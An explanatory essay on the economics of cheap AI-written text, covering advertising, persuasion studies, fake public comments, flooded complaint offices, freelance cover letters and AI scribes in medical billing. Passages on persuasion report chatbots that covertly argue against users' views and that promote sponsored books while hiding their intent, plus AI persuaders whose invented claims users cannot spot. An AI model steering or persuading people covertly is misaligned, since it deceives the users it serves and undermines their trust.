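AI has made advertisements much cheaper to produce, and the results are at least as good as before. The early evidence comes from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) found that people in 2023 clicked on 0.76 per cent of advertisements with AI-made images and 0.65 per cent of those with human-made ones. The difference disappeared in comparisons of advertisements from the same campaign on the same days.

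AI did better in later tests. The Decoder describes a field study on Google's display network in which wholly AI-made advertisements got 19 per cent more clicks than human-made ones. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reports that in an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, AI-made images had a click rate of 0.98 per cent, compared with 0.65 per cent for a professional designer's images.

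Meta has gone furthest in combining AI with testing. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 human-written advertisements against 40 that an AI had developed from them. The best AI version got 45.1 per cent more engagement (such as clicks) than the best human one, and the top six were all AI versions.

Part of this advantage comes from having more attempts. If the two kinds had been equally good, all of the top six would still have come from the 40 AI versions about 24 per cent of the time. Two more experiments gave similar leads, of 46.7 and 36.2 per cent, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But the software was poor at predicting which of its own versions would work, and the one it ranked highest finished 43rd out of 50. Advertisers can now write as many versions as they like, but they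 still have to show them to real people to find the good one, which takes space they could have given to an advertisement they already knew was good.

A click rate also measures only how one advertiser did. In early 2024, Jiang and colleagues gave about 35,000 advertisers on Facebook one of two AI writing tools. One imitated good advertisements, and Meta had trained the other on records of what people clicked. Advertisers with the click-trained tool got 6.7 per cent more clicks per view, a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, and made 18.5 per cent more versions of their text. The number of times people saw their advertisements didn't change. Both groups were competing for Facebook users' attention, so some of the extra clicks might otherwise have gone to other advertisers.

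When every advertiser has the better tool, the gain might go to the platform. Suppose two shoe shops bid for the same 100 views, and each click is worth $2 to either shop. Without the tool, the views bring 3.1 clicks, worth $6.20. If only one shop gets the tool, the views are worth $6.60 to it, so it can win them by bidding just over $6.20 and keep about 40 cents. Once both shops have the tool, they bid each other up to $6.60, so the platform gets the extra 40 cents and the shops are no better off than before.

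The saving on writing is different because it doesn't depend on the number of views. If AI saves each shop $500 on a campaign, the views are worth no more than before, so neither shop has a reason to bid more and each keeps the $500. But a third shop that couldn't afford a copywriter may now join the auction and push up the price of the space. That would cut into the first two shops' savings and benefit the platform, but it could also benefit buyers if the third shop sells cheaper shoes.

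None of these experiments measured whether product prices fell, but one set of tests at an online retailer did track sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found no significant change in sales when the retailer used AI to rewrite product titles for its Google advertisements. The retailer also used AI to write letters disputing chargebacks, in which a customer's bank takes back a payment. Its own analysts estimated that the letters raised sellers' success rate by 15 per cent. Each dispute a seller wins is a loss for someone else, although some of the customers' claims were presumably false.

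### Does AI make persuasion more decisive?

AI could let rivals in a contest of persuasion produce more arguments for the same money. It could also make the side that puts in more effort more likely to win, which would lead rivals to spend more.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions in writing with either an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The researchers later coached 43 of the debaters on how the AI had won, and also tested an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a person.

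| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The points are on a 100-point scale of agreement. When limited to human length and speed, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, so its advantage seems to come from volume. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five and still tied with the restricted AI.

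Across the groups in the study, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If two campaigns reach the same voter and their effects simply subtract, only the ratio of their claims matters, as in the contest formula. If both campaigns then tripled their claims, the voter would hear more persuasion, but the net effect would stay the same. This is only a projection, since nobody in the study heard from two opposing AIs.

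Voters who hear 37 claims from each side could become better informed, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if both sides use the same few AI systems, the companies that build them gain power because they can decide which positions the systems argue for.

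The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign and its opponent would both have to keep persuading people if they wanted lasting support.

In another part of the study, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while professional canvassers raised donations by 7 pence. The AI resembles Turner's gifted fundraiser. The experiment offered only one charity, so it can't show whether the money would otherwise have gone to another.

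All these people were paid to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The study gave 3,160 people a chatbot, which for some of them quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation.

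The chatbot had few opportunities to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. People whose conversations offered more opportunities were no more persuaded. The people it was meant to persuade also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

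AI has made arguments plentiful, but attention is still scarce. Rivals who can all argue well will compete to be heard, and whoever controls access to an audience can charge for it, as Facebook does with its advertising space.

Persuasion works much better when people ask a chatbot what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let about 2,000 people choose an e-book and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent did. If a fifth of the books people saw were sponsored, chatbot users were about 6.3 times as likely to choose a given sponsored book as a given unsponsored one, compared with 1.2 times for search page users. A "Sponsored" label and a warning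 made no significant difference.

The sponsored books were no better than the others, and people were no more likely to keep the book they had chosen when offered a dollar instead. The chatbot moved sales from one book to another without making people want books more. AI did make the contest more decisive here, because paying for promotion bought a much larger lead. Publishers would have good reason to bid for that lead, and most of its value could end up with the chatbot's owner.

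### Shoppers that ignore advertisements

An AI agent that chooses products for its user could have the opposite effect. It can read every listing, so it doesn't need an advertisement to learn that a product exists, and a champion runner's endorsement of a shoe needn't influence its choice. Sellers would then have less reason to pay for publicity and more reason to improve the product or cut the price.

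Sellers could also tailor their listings to AI shopping agents. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) mention in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that retailers already change their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) finds that different AI models buy very different things from the same selection, so a seller could gain by studying what each model tends to buy. If every seller did this, the money now spent on advertisements would go to rewriting product descriptions for machines.

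Prices may not fall either. In the model by Guo and colleagues, three sellers offer products of different quality, and each must charge everyone the same price. Suppose 100 shoppers would pay up to $50 for the middle product, and an AI shows it to 100 more who would pay only $22. Selling to the first group at $50 brings in $5,000, while selling to all 200 at $22 brings in $4,400, so the seller keeps the price at $50. In some versions of the model, prices rise when shoppers get an AI. An assistant that shortlists the two best products can also leave a shopper worse off, because seeing a cheaper product next to the best one draws attention away from quality and toward price.

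Much depends on who pays for the agent. A company funded by users' subscriptions has reason to make its agent find them the best product. If sponsors pay instead, the company has reason to have the agent promote their products, as the chatbot did in the e-book experiment. Competition might help. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that an AI answer service with stronger rivals does better to leave advertisements out of more of its answers. But users can punish a biased service only if they notice the bias. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7 per cent of people still chose a sponsored book, and fewer than 15 per cent reported any bias.

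## What happens when comments, complaints and applications cost nothing to write?

Cities have to read residents' complaints, regulators invite comments on new rules, and employers invite applications, so the people writing to them don't have to pay for attention as advertisers do. These institutions used to rely, mostly without planning to, on the effort of writing to limit how many submissions they received and to signal each writer's interest or ability.

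People make more requests when it is easier to do so, even without AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 per cent, as Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) note in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*.

Suppose 1,000 residents have a problem that a city's complaints office could fix. For 150 of them the problem is serious, and fixing it is worth $100. For the other 850 it is minor and worth $10. A letter takes two hours, which people value at $40, and 50 of the residents with serious problems can't write one. The office gets 100 letters, all about serious problems. It has enough staff to look into 200, so it deals with every one.

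Now AI writes the letters for free and makes every problem sound serious, so all 1,000 residents send one. If the staff pick 200 at random, they help only about 30 residents with serious problems, instead of 100. The total value of the office's work falls from $10,000 to $4,700. But residents no longer spend $4,000 worth of time writing letters, so their net gain falls by less, from $6,000 to $4,700. About 10 of the 30 residents with serious problems who get help could not have written a letter before.

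### Eighteen million fake comments

Floods of low-effort comments predate chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Tali Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*.

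An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repealing the net neutrality rules, or about 49 cents each. The marketing companies it hired copied names and addresses they had already collected, and one used stolen data that had been posted online. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. A 19-year-old in California sent more than 7.7 million fake comments in support of net neutrality, and a source the investigators couldn't identify sent over 1.6 million more. The fakes nearly cancelled out, with about 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against, and the FCC repealed the rules.

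Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law focuses on the substance of the arguments and doesn't require agencies to consider how many people send them. But a large number of comments can be useful to a politician. According to internal documents, the organisers of the broadband campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

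Even the official count of comments can be inflated. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's website for comments, could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tried this on one proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants when there were about 164,000.

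AI makes fake comments harder to recognise. Farrell and Schneier argue in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators detected the 2017 scheme because it was relatively crude, whereas AI can write huge numbers of comments that look genuine. Cruder methods are still in use. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a rule on retirement savings, some of them in the names of dead people.

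The best-documented recent case comes from Southern California, where the regional air pollution agency proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that over 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted software for political campaigns. An agenda item usually gets only a handful of comments. In June 2025 the board rejected the proposal 7 to 5.

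The headline is stronger than the evidence. The agency asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written, and only five answered. Two said yes, and three knew nothing about the letters. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent, and it isn't clear what role AI played in the campaign. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules, and from a federal prosecutor who had threatened to challenge the rules in court.

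### Longer complaints

A complaint or a request for information is harder to set aside than a comment, because the sender usually wants something specific and may have a right to it. In Britain, a caseworker for one member of parliament says AI writes about half the emails the office receives, and lawyers for local governments say complaints that once ran to two pages are often ten times longer, according to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a summary of a *Guardian* report.

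The counts from public bodies are less dramatic. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, but that was only 5 per cent above the previous peak, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. Length may be the larger burden. If a council used to receive 100 two-page complaints and now receives 105 twenty-page ones, its staff have 2,100 pages to read instead of 200. They also have to find the real grievance among repetitions, invented facts and foreign court rulings that don't apply in Britain.

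Schmitz and colleagues looked for such surges in 12 countries and found 84 likely cases in 11 of them. They included a case only if an official or another reputable source blamed AI. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. In German social courts, some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Officials notice AI-written text more easily than a rise in the number of requests, so the 90 per cent figure may partly reflect which changes they report. The dataset can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT.

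Businesses do this too. US federal agencies often ask companies what they could supply before buying something. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* that AI-written answers have inundated them. A company has good reason to answer every inquiry if answering takes no effort and might lead to a contract.

Many of the extra requests are not part of a contest. Some governments budget on the assumption that many people who qualify for a benefit won't claim it. If a chatbot helps them claim, the government pays more, but the money goes to people entitled to it. A property tax appeal is closer to a contest, at least when the city needs to raise a fixed sum, because lowering one household's bill raises the bills of others. Computer Weekly estimates that an AI agent could research, write and submit such an appeal in Britain with one click,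 for about 12 pence. A correct appeal makes the tax fairer, but at that price it's worth appealing even when the chance of success is very small.

### Can public bodies keep up by using AI?

AI should be good at sorting comments on a proposed rule, because they all concern the same document. Reading 20,000 comments at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours. Software could group them into, say, 60 arguments, and officials could read a few examples of each. Little would be lost, because what matters legally is the arguments made, not the number of comments.

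*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on American AI policy, excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages because earlier research had found that such comments rarely contain anything substantive. Individuals wrote about 80 per cent of the excluded comments, and most of the rest were form letters. But anyone can now get past a two-page minimum by asking a chatbot for three pages. A company could also ask for 500 different objections to a rule. Officials would have to consider them all, because a court might overturn the rule if they overlooked a good one.

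Complaints, like court filings, need individual attention. Wiltshire Council is considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft first replies, but staff would still have to check the facts and make the decision.

Nobody seems to have measured whether agencies that use AI keep up better than those that don't. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues found, governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools, mostly for a single step, such as judging whether comments were favourable. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain moderate so far. The GMB union, which represents MPs' staff, says that caseloads have at least doubled in some offices and that AI hasn't lightened the work. *The Economist* predicts that the British state's ability to function will soon get "dramatically worse", according to The Living Library's *How AI is breaking the British state*.

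Officials who use AI also take legal and political risks. Former US officials warn that courts may overturn rules agencies made with its help, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Davey complains in *The Slop Gap* (2026) that the British press criticises members of parliament for answering constituents with AI, even though so many of the constituents' letters come from AI.

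People start to write for software when they know software will read their work. Companies' annual reports are an early example, because investment firms have long had computers scan them for good and bad news. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang found that the more often computers downloaded a company's reports, the easier the company made them for software to process. These companies also cut back on words marked as negative in a well-known word list for financial software. A comment campaign could do something similar by testing its letters on the same kind of AI that the agency uses.

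### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Job applicants want to show that they are able as well as interested. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how effectively written applications showed both on Freelancer.com, a website where people worldwide bid for short online jobs. They used about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application consists of a price and a short written proposal. The site recorded when each worker opened the job description and when they applied, and the time between the two is a rough measure of effort.

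Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description, and counted double. The other four were about general qualities such as grammar and experience. A proposal got no points for tailoring if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The final scores ran from 0 to 18.

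Before ChatGPT, raising the score by one standard deviation, or about 3 points, improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering their price by $26. In the spring and summer of 2024, an increase of one standard deviation was worth only $15. The value of a single point fell by a larger proportion, from about $9.20 to $3.30, because the scores had become more spread out.

Employers had good reason to give proposals less attention. Proposals that took longer to write used to score higher, and workers who spent more time on them were also more likely to do the job well if hired. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower, and high scores no longer predicted good work.

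| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Average minutes per application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| All applicants' minutes per job | 42.5 | 67.7 |
| Applications the employer considered | about 12 | about 17 |

Workers spent 27 per cent less time on each application but sent so many more that the total time they spent applying for each job rose by about 59 per cent. If the number of applications had stayed the same, they would have saved about 11 minutes per job. The extra applications took about 36 minutes, so the absorbed share was about 3.2. This assumes that AI caused the whole increase, but more people may have been looking for this kind of work. The times are also rough, because many are missing and the later average covers only part of 2024. Each job still went to only one person, and the number of jobs per month in the sample fell slightly.

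Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals to see who would lose if they became useless. In the model, the most able fifth of workers got 19 per cent fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14 per cent more. Able workers tend to charge more, so they do badly when employers have little except price to judge them by. Average pay fell by 5 per cent, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent, partly because nobody spent time on proposals.

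This is a simulation of an extreme case. Real proposals kept some of their value, and employers could look for other evidence. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how employers responded after Freelancer.com introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023, using 5.8 million applications for over 114,000 jobs. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 per cent, while the link between a worker's record on the site and a reply grew 22 per cent stronger. They found no change in the number of hires, the number of jobs completed or workers' earnings, though they call this result preliminary.

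The totals could stay the same even if different people got the jobs. When employers rely more on past work, newcomers have a harder time getting the first job they need to build a record. A good letter used to be one way to get that job without a record.

### When writing help does no harm

Help with writing doesn't have to make hiring worse. Cui and colleagues cite work by Wiles, Munyikwa and others, who found that writing help from older, non-generative software improved applicants' chances of being hired on a similar website without making employers less satisfied. We'd expect this if clear writing mainly helps employers understand what a worker can do. For example, a programmer with poor English may be excellent at programming, and a clearer application helps an employer see that.

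The two results are compatible if the kind of help matters. Older software could correct a sentence, but it couldn't read a job description and write as if the worker had thought about it. Galdin and Silbert found that employers had been willing to pay for tailoring but not for general qualities like good grammar. That doesn't explain why better grammar helped workers get hired in the other study, though the two websites may attract different employers.

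The effect also depends on who benefits most from AI. Suppose an able applicant's letter would score 8 without AI and a weak applicant's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the first and 5 to the second, both score 9 and the employer can't tell the applicants apart by their letters. If AI adds 5 to the first and 1 to the second, the gap grows from 4 points to 8. The economist Bo Cowgill finds that both outcomes are possible, according to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode about the research.

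Most of the evidence so far points to the first outcome. On Freelancer.com, workers who had written less tailored letters before the AI tool gained the most from it. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but these applicants didn't get more interviews because the improvements were in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by humans, though in practice they can rarely tell which letters those are.

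An able applicant can still stand out by editing the AI's draft. Most workers on Freelancer.com sent the draft with little or no change. Those who spent one standard deviation longer on editing had a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, a large difference given that the average AI-assisted application had about a 0.44 per cent chance. Workers may have edited most when they already had a good chance, so editing may explain only part of the difference.

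### Journals, grants and short stories

Academics were in an arms race to publish in journals long before AI. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, cites research on the five leading economics journals. They received nearly twice as many papers a year in the early 2010s as in the 1970s but published fewer. The share they accepted fell from about 15 to 6 per cent, and the average published paper became almost three times as long. Some of the extra pages surely made the research more reliable, but economists as a group couldn't publish more in these journals by working harder.

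In Wang's own model, the same thing happens to applicants for doctoral programmes when they all get AI. If 200 people with strong applications compete for 100 places, each has an even chance. If AI raises the number of strong applications to 400, the chance falls to one in four, and applicants can end up worse off despite being more productive. The same goes for research grants when the budget is fixed.

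*Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, stopped accepting submissions in 2023 because so many were written by AI. It later reopened with a method for telling AI-written stories from human ones. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) doubt that any such method can work for long.

They also make a good case for the technology. Rich people have always been able to pay someone to improve a letter to a politician or a job application, as well-funded scientists could for help with their English. AI offers the same help to everyone. Schneier and Sanders think AI does good when it helps a citizen describe a personal experience to a legislator, but does harm when a lobbyist uses it to invent a thousand citizens.

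This is a useful way to judge who should be allowed to use AI, but it doesn't solve the problem for the people who have to read the submissions. In the complaints office example, every letter was honest and came from a real person, yet the office helped fewer people with serious problems. Schneier and Sanders agree that institutions can't cope with the larger volume, and recommend that they adopt AI of their own. But even a perfect AI reader would only make doctoral admissions fairer, since the number of places would stay the same.

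### What each remedy costs honest people

Institutions can limit how much people send, look for evidence that is harder to fake, or get better at reading what they receive, but every remedy also burdens some people who have done nothing wrong.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it costs honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Number of submissions | Money, which poor people may not have |
| Cap per person | Number of submissions | Chances, above all for newcomers |
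| Identity check | Fake and repeat senders | Privacy, and access for people without the right documents |
| Word limit or fixed form | Length | Room to explain an unusual case |
| Interview | Reliance on written text | Time, and sometimes travel |
| Lottery | Reward for polishing | The best applicants' advantage |
| AI reader | Reading time | The risk of a mistake that no person notices |

A fee can work well. If the complaints office charged $15, residents with minor problems wouldn't write, because a fix is worth only $10 to them. Suppose 30 of the 150 residents with serious problems couldn't afford the fee. The office could deal with complaints from all the other 120, compared with 100 before AI. Each would pay $15 instead of spending $40 worth of time, and the office could use the money to hire staff. But if more than 50 couldn't afford the fee, fewer serious problems would reach the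 office than before AI. Fees are also illegal for many services, including welfare applications in many countries. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests in response to AI.

Freelancer.com limits how many applications members can send each month, but they can pay to raise the limit. In 2023, free members could send 6 a month, while an $8.95 plan allowed 100, or about 9 cents each. With 63 applicants per job, an average free member would need at least ten months to win one coding job, up from about five months with 29 applicants. A limit that nobody could pay to raise would mean fewer competitors for everyone. It would also restore some of the lost information, since people with only six applications would save them for the jobs they wanted most.

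Identity checks would have stopped the teenager who sent 7.7 million comments, but they don't prevent a real person from sending a 200-page complaint. Gaffney's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* suggests that organisations consider fixed formats or reasonable word limits to deal with long complaints. A limit also helps because a person who has to cut 20 pages to two must decide what the complaint is about.

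Interviews make sense when a job is worth the time they take. An employer on Freelancer.com who spent 15 minutes with each of the 17 applicants under consideration would need more than four hours to fill a job that pays about $108. Four hours is not long to spend filling a permanent post, but an employer with 1,000 letters that look good still has to decide whom to interview.

A lottery may be the best remedy for grants, at least when reviewers can identify good proposals but can't rank them reliably. Suppose a funder can afford 50 grants and receives 500 proposals, of which 150 are good enough. If it draws 50 of the 150 at random, each has a one-in-three chance, and applicants gain nothing by polishing a proposal that is already good enough. In the contest model, the random draw lowers decisiveness and therefore spending. An outstanding proposal that reviewers would certainly have chosen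 would also have only a one-in-three chance, so the funder might choose a few obvious winners before the draw. The funder would also need to cap entries per researcher, because otherwise someone could use AI to submit ten acceptable proposals and get ten chances.

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to turn first to fees, caps and similar obstacles because these are quick to introduce. Better forms and digital identity systems would exclude fewer people but can take years to build, so a government that starts on them only after submissions surge will probably end up charging fees.

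## Are hospitals and insurers spending their AI savings on fighting over bills?

American doctors and hospitals collect most of their money from insurers after treatment. Providers and insurers both employ people to argue about how much the insurer owes, and both now use AI for this work. The clearest effect so far is that doctors bill more per visit. Some insurers have responded by cutting what they pay.

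### How a visit gets its price

After a visit, the doctor's office sends the insurer a claim. As Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues explain in *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, the claim lists one or more of 13,000 codes for medical services, plus diagnosis codes that justify them. A contract with the insurer sets the price of each service, but the government sets prices for Medicare, which mainly covers older people, and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. Doctors bill office visits at levels up to 5. Higher levels pay more and are for longer visits or patients with more complicated problems. Hospitals generally get a lump sum for each stay, and the sum is larger if the patient had complications.

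The insurer can pay the claim, pay part of it or deny it. The doctor can then give up, send a corrected claim or appeal. For some treatments, the insurer also requires its approval in advance, which is called prior authorization.

An argument over whether a past visit was level 3 or level 4 is a contest over money, because the patient has already had the care. Other checks can do more. Dunn and colleagues note that denials may deter fraud, and prior authorization can prevent needless treatment. Prior authorization may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5 per cent, according to PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with hospitals, insurers and technology companies. That figure doesn't show how much of the avoided treatment was needless. PHTI estimates that each round of request and review costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. Insurers initially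 deny about one request in ten, so there is $600 to $800 of paperwork for each denial. That is worth paying to prevent a useless $5,000 operation, but not for a denial that the insurer reverses a month later.

### What the disputes cost

PHTI cites an estimate that administrative complexity wastes $266 billion a year in American health care. Much of this waste would exist even if hospitals and insurers weren't fighting over bills. For example, four large insurers between them require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but only 3 per cent of those codes require it at all four, and keeping track of the differences costs money.

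Dunn and colleagues measured billing disputes more directly, with records of what happened to claims from 2013 to 2015:

| | Medicaid | Medicare | Commercial insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the first claim | $102 | $135 | $183 |
| Visits with at least one denied item | 24.2% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Doctors' loss from billing problems, as a share of the visit's value | 17.6% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

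The loss includes the money doctors never collect and the cost of trying to collect it. The uncollected money came to about $15 on the average Medicaid claim, so most of the loss was money Medicaid kept rather than the cost of haggling.

Patients still suffered, because some doctors stopped accepting them. Among doctors who moved between states, a rise of about 10 percentage points in billing losses cut the chance of accepting Medicaid patients by 0.8 points. A comparably large difference in Medicaid's fees changed that chance by 0.6 points. Dunn and colleagues calculate that Medicaid could cut its fees by 10 per cent and its denials by 20 per cent, keep as many doctors, and save $10 a visit. Keeping denials at their present level would therefore be worthwhile only if it brought at least $10 a visit in other benefits, such as less fraud.

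Arbitration over surprise bills from providers outside the insurer's network is closer to a pure contest. Jones (2026), in *The Price Tag for the No Surprises Act*, counts 2.2 million disputes in 2025. Fees came to about $1.4 billion, or roughly $630 a dispute, and arbitrators awarded providers $12.6 billion more than the benchmark rate. These figures come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers. They leave out what the two sides spent preparing their cases and don't show how much AI contributed.

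### AI notes and higher bills

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's notes, and other software suggests billing codes. The share of clinicians who use AI for notes or coding rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026, according to a survey cited in GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026). Estimates of the time saved vary widely. PHTI reports about two hours per doctor per year, while GAO cites a study that found savings of two minutes per appointment, or nearly an hour a week for a doctor with 29 appointments. Several evaluations have also found less burnout.

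Better notes can raise the bill because insurers pay based on what the doctor writes down. A busy doctor might discuss three illnesses with a patient and record only one. A scribe records all three, and the visit may then qualify for a higher billing level.

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not. In an analysis of 1.2 million visits, adopters billed 0.04 more relative value units per visit. Medicare prices doctors' work in these units, which are worth about $32 each. Adopters' weekly total rose by 1.81 units, or $3,044 a year. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week, an increase of 2.8 per cent according to UCSF.

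Unlike an extra visit, a higher bill for the same visit adds no production. The 2.8 per cent figure implies about 29 visits a week, and 0.04 extra units on each comes to about 1.2 units. Higher billing per visit could account for as much as two thirds of the extra money. The split is rough because the estimates come from separate calculations, and some of the higher bills may reflect additional services. The doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways.

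Scribe companies, which have good reason to publicise their best results, advertise much larger gains. PHTI cites a case study of the scribe Suki in which revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the UCSF figure.

### Better records or inflated bills?

Hospitals and technology companies argue that doctors used to bill too little. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* studied six health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at high levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. Trilliant thinks fuller documentation is the likely reason. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, one of its researchers said doctors may have billed too little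 because their notes were incomplete or they feared fraud charges. But the study period began years before AI scribes were common, so scribes can't have caused the whole rise.

Another explanation, from the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is that patients are older and sicker and that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals.

In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) at BCBSA's data company examined insurance claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 and found a pattern that ageing can't easily explain. They looked closely at anaemia after childbirth, a diagnosis that can raise the payment for a maternity stay.

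| Share of maternity stays | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia, hospitals with fast growth in the diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Anaemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Blood transfusion, fast-growth hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Blood transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growth hospitals started well below the others, so they may have been missing real cases. Catching up would explain about half of their increase. The rest took them far above the others, although transfusions rose only slightly. Transfusions are an imperfect test, because even at the other hospitals, most women with the diagnosis didn't get one. An insurer's audit found stronger evidence of unjustified diagnoses at one extreme hospital system, which had raised its rate from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent. Fewer than a fifth of the audited cases met the clinical criteria.

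Whether AI was responsible is less clear. Wennberg and colleagues inferred its role from the timing and from press releases, without knowing which hospitals in the data used it. In the tenth of hospitals where complicated stays of all kinds increased fastest, the share of such stays rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent. More than half of that rise came before the end of 2023, in what the researchers treat as the period before significant AI adoption. Earlier studies also found that hospitals billed for increasingly severe illness in the 2010s.

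BCBSA nevertheless attributes about $2.3 billion of extra spending nationwide to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding, including $663 million for hospital stays. A newer BCBSA analysis gives $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). GAO, which has no stake in the dispute, considers the overall effect on spending uncertain. Researchers at the UMN School of Public Health are working on a nationwide study.

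Providers' private admissions may be better evidence than either side's publications. Caroline Pearson, PHTI's executive director, said investors, insurers and providers had all privately agreed that AI scribes were raising the level of billing (Advisory Board, 2026). Their agreement doesn't settle whether the higher billing codes are accurate.

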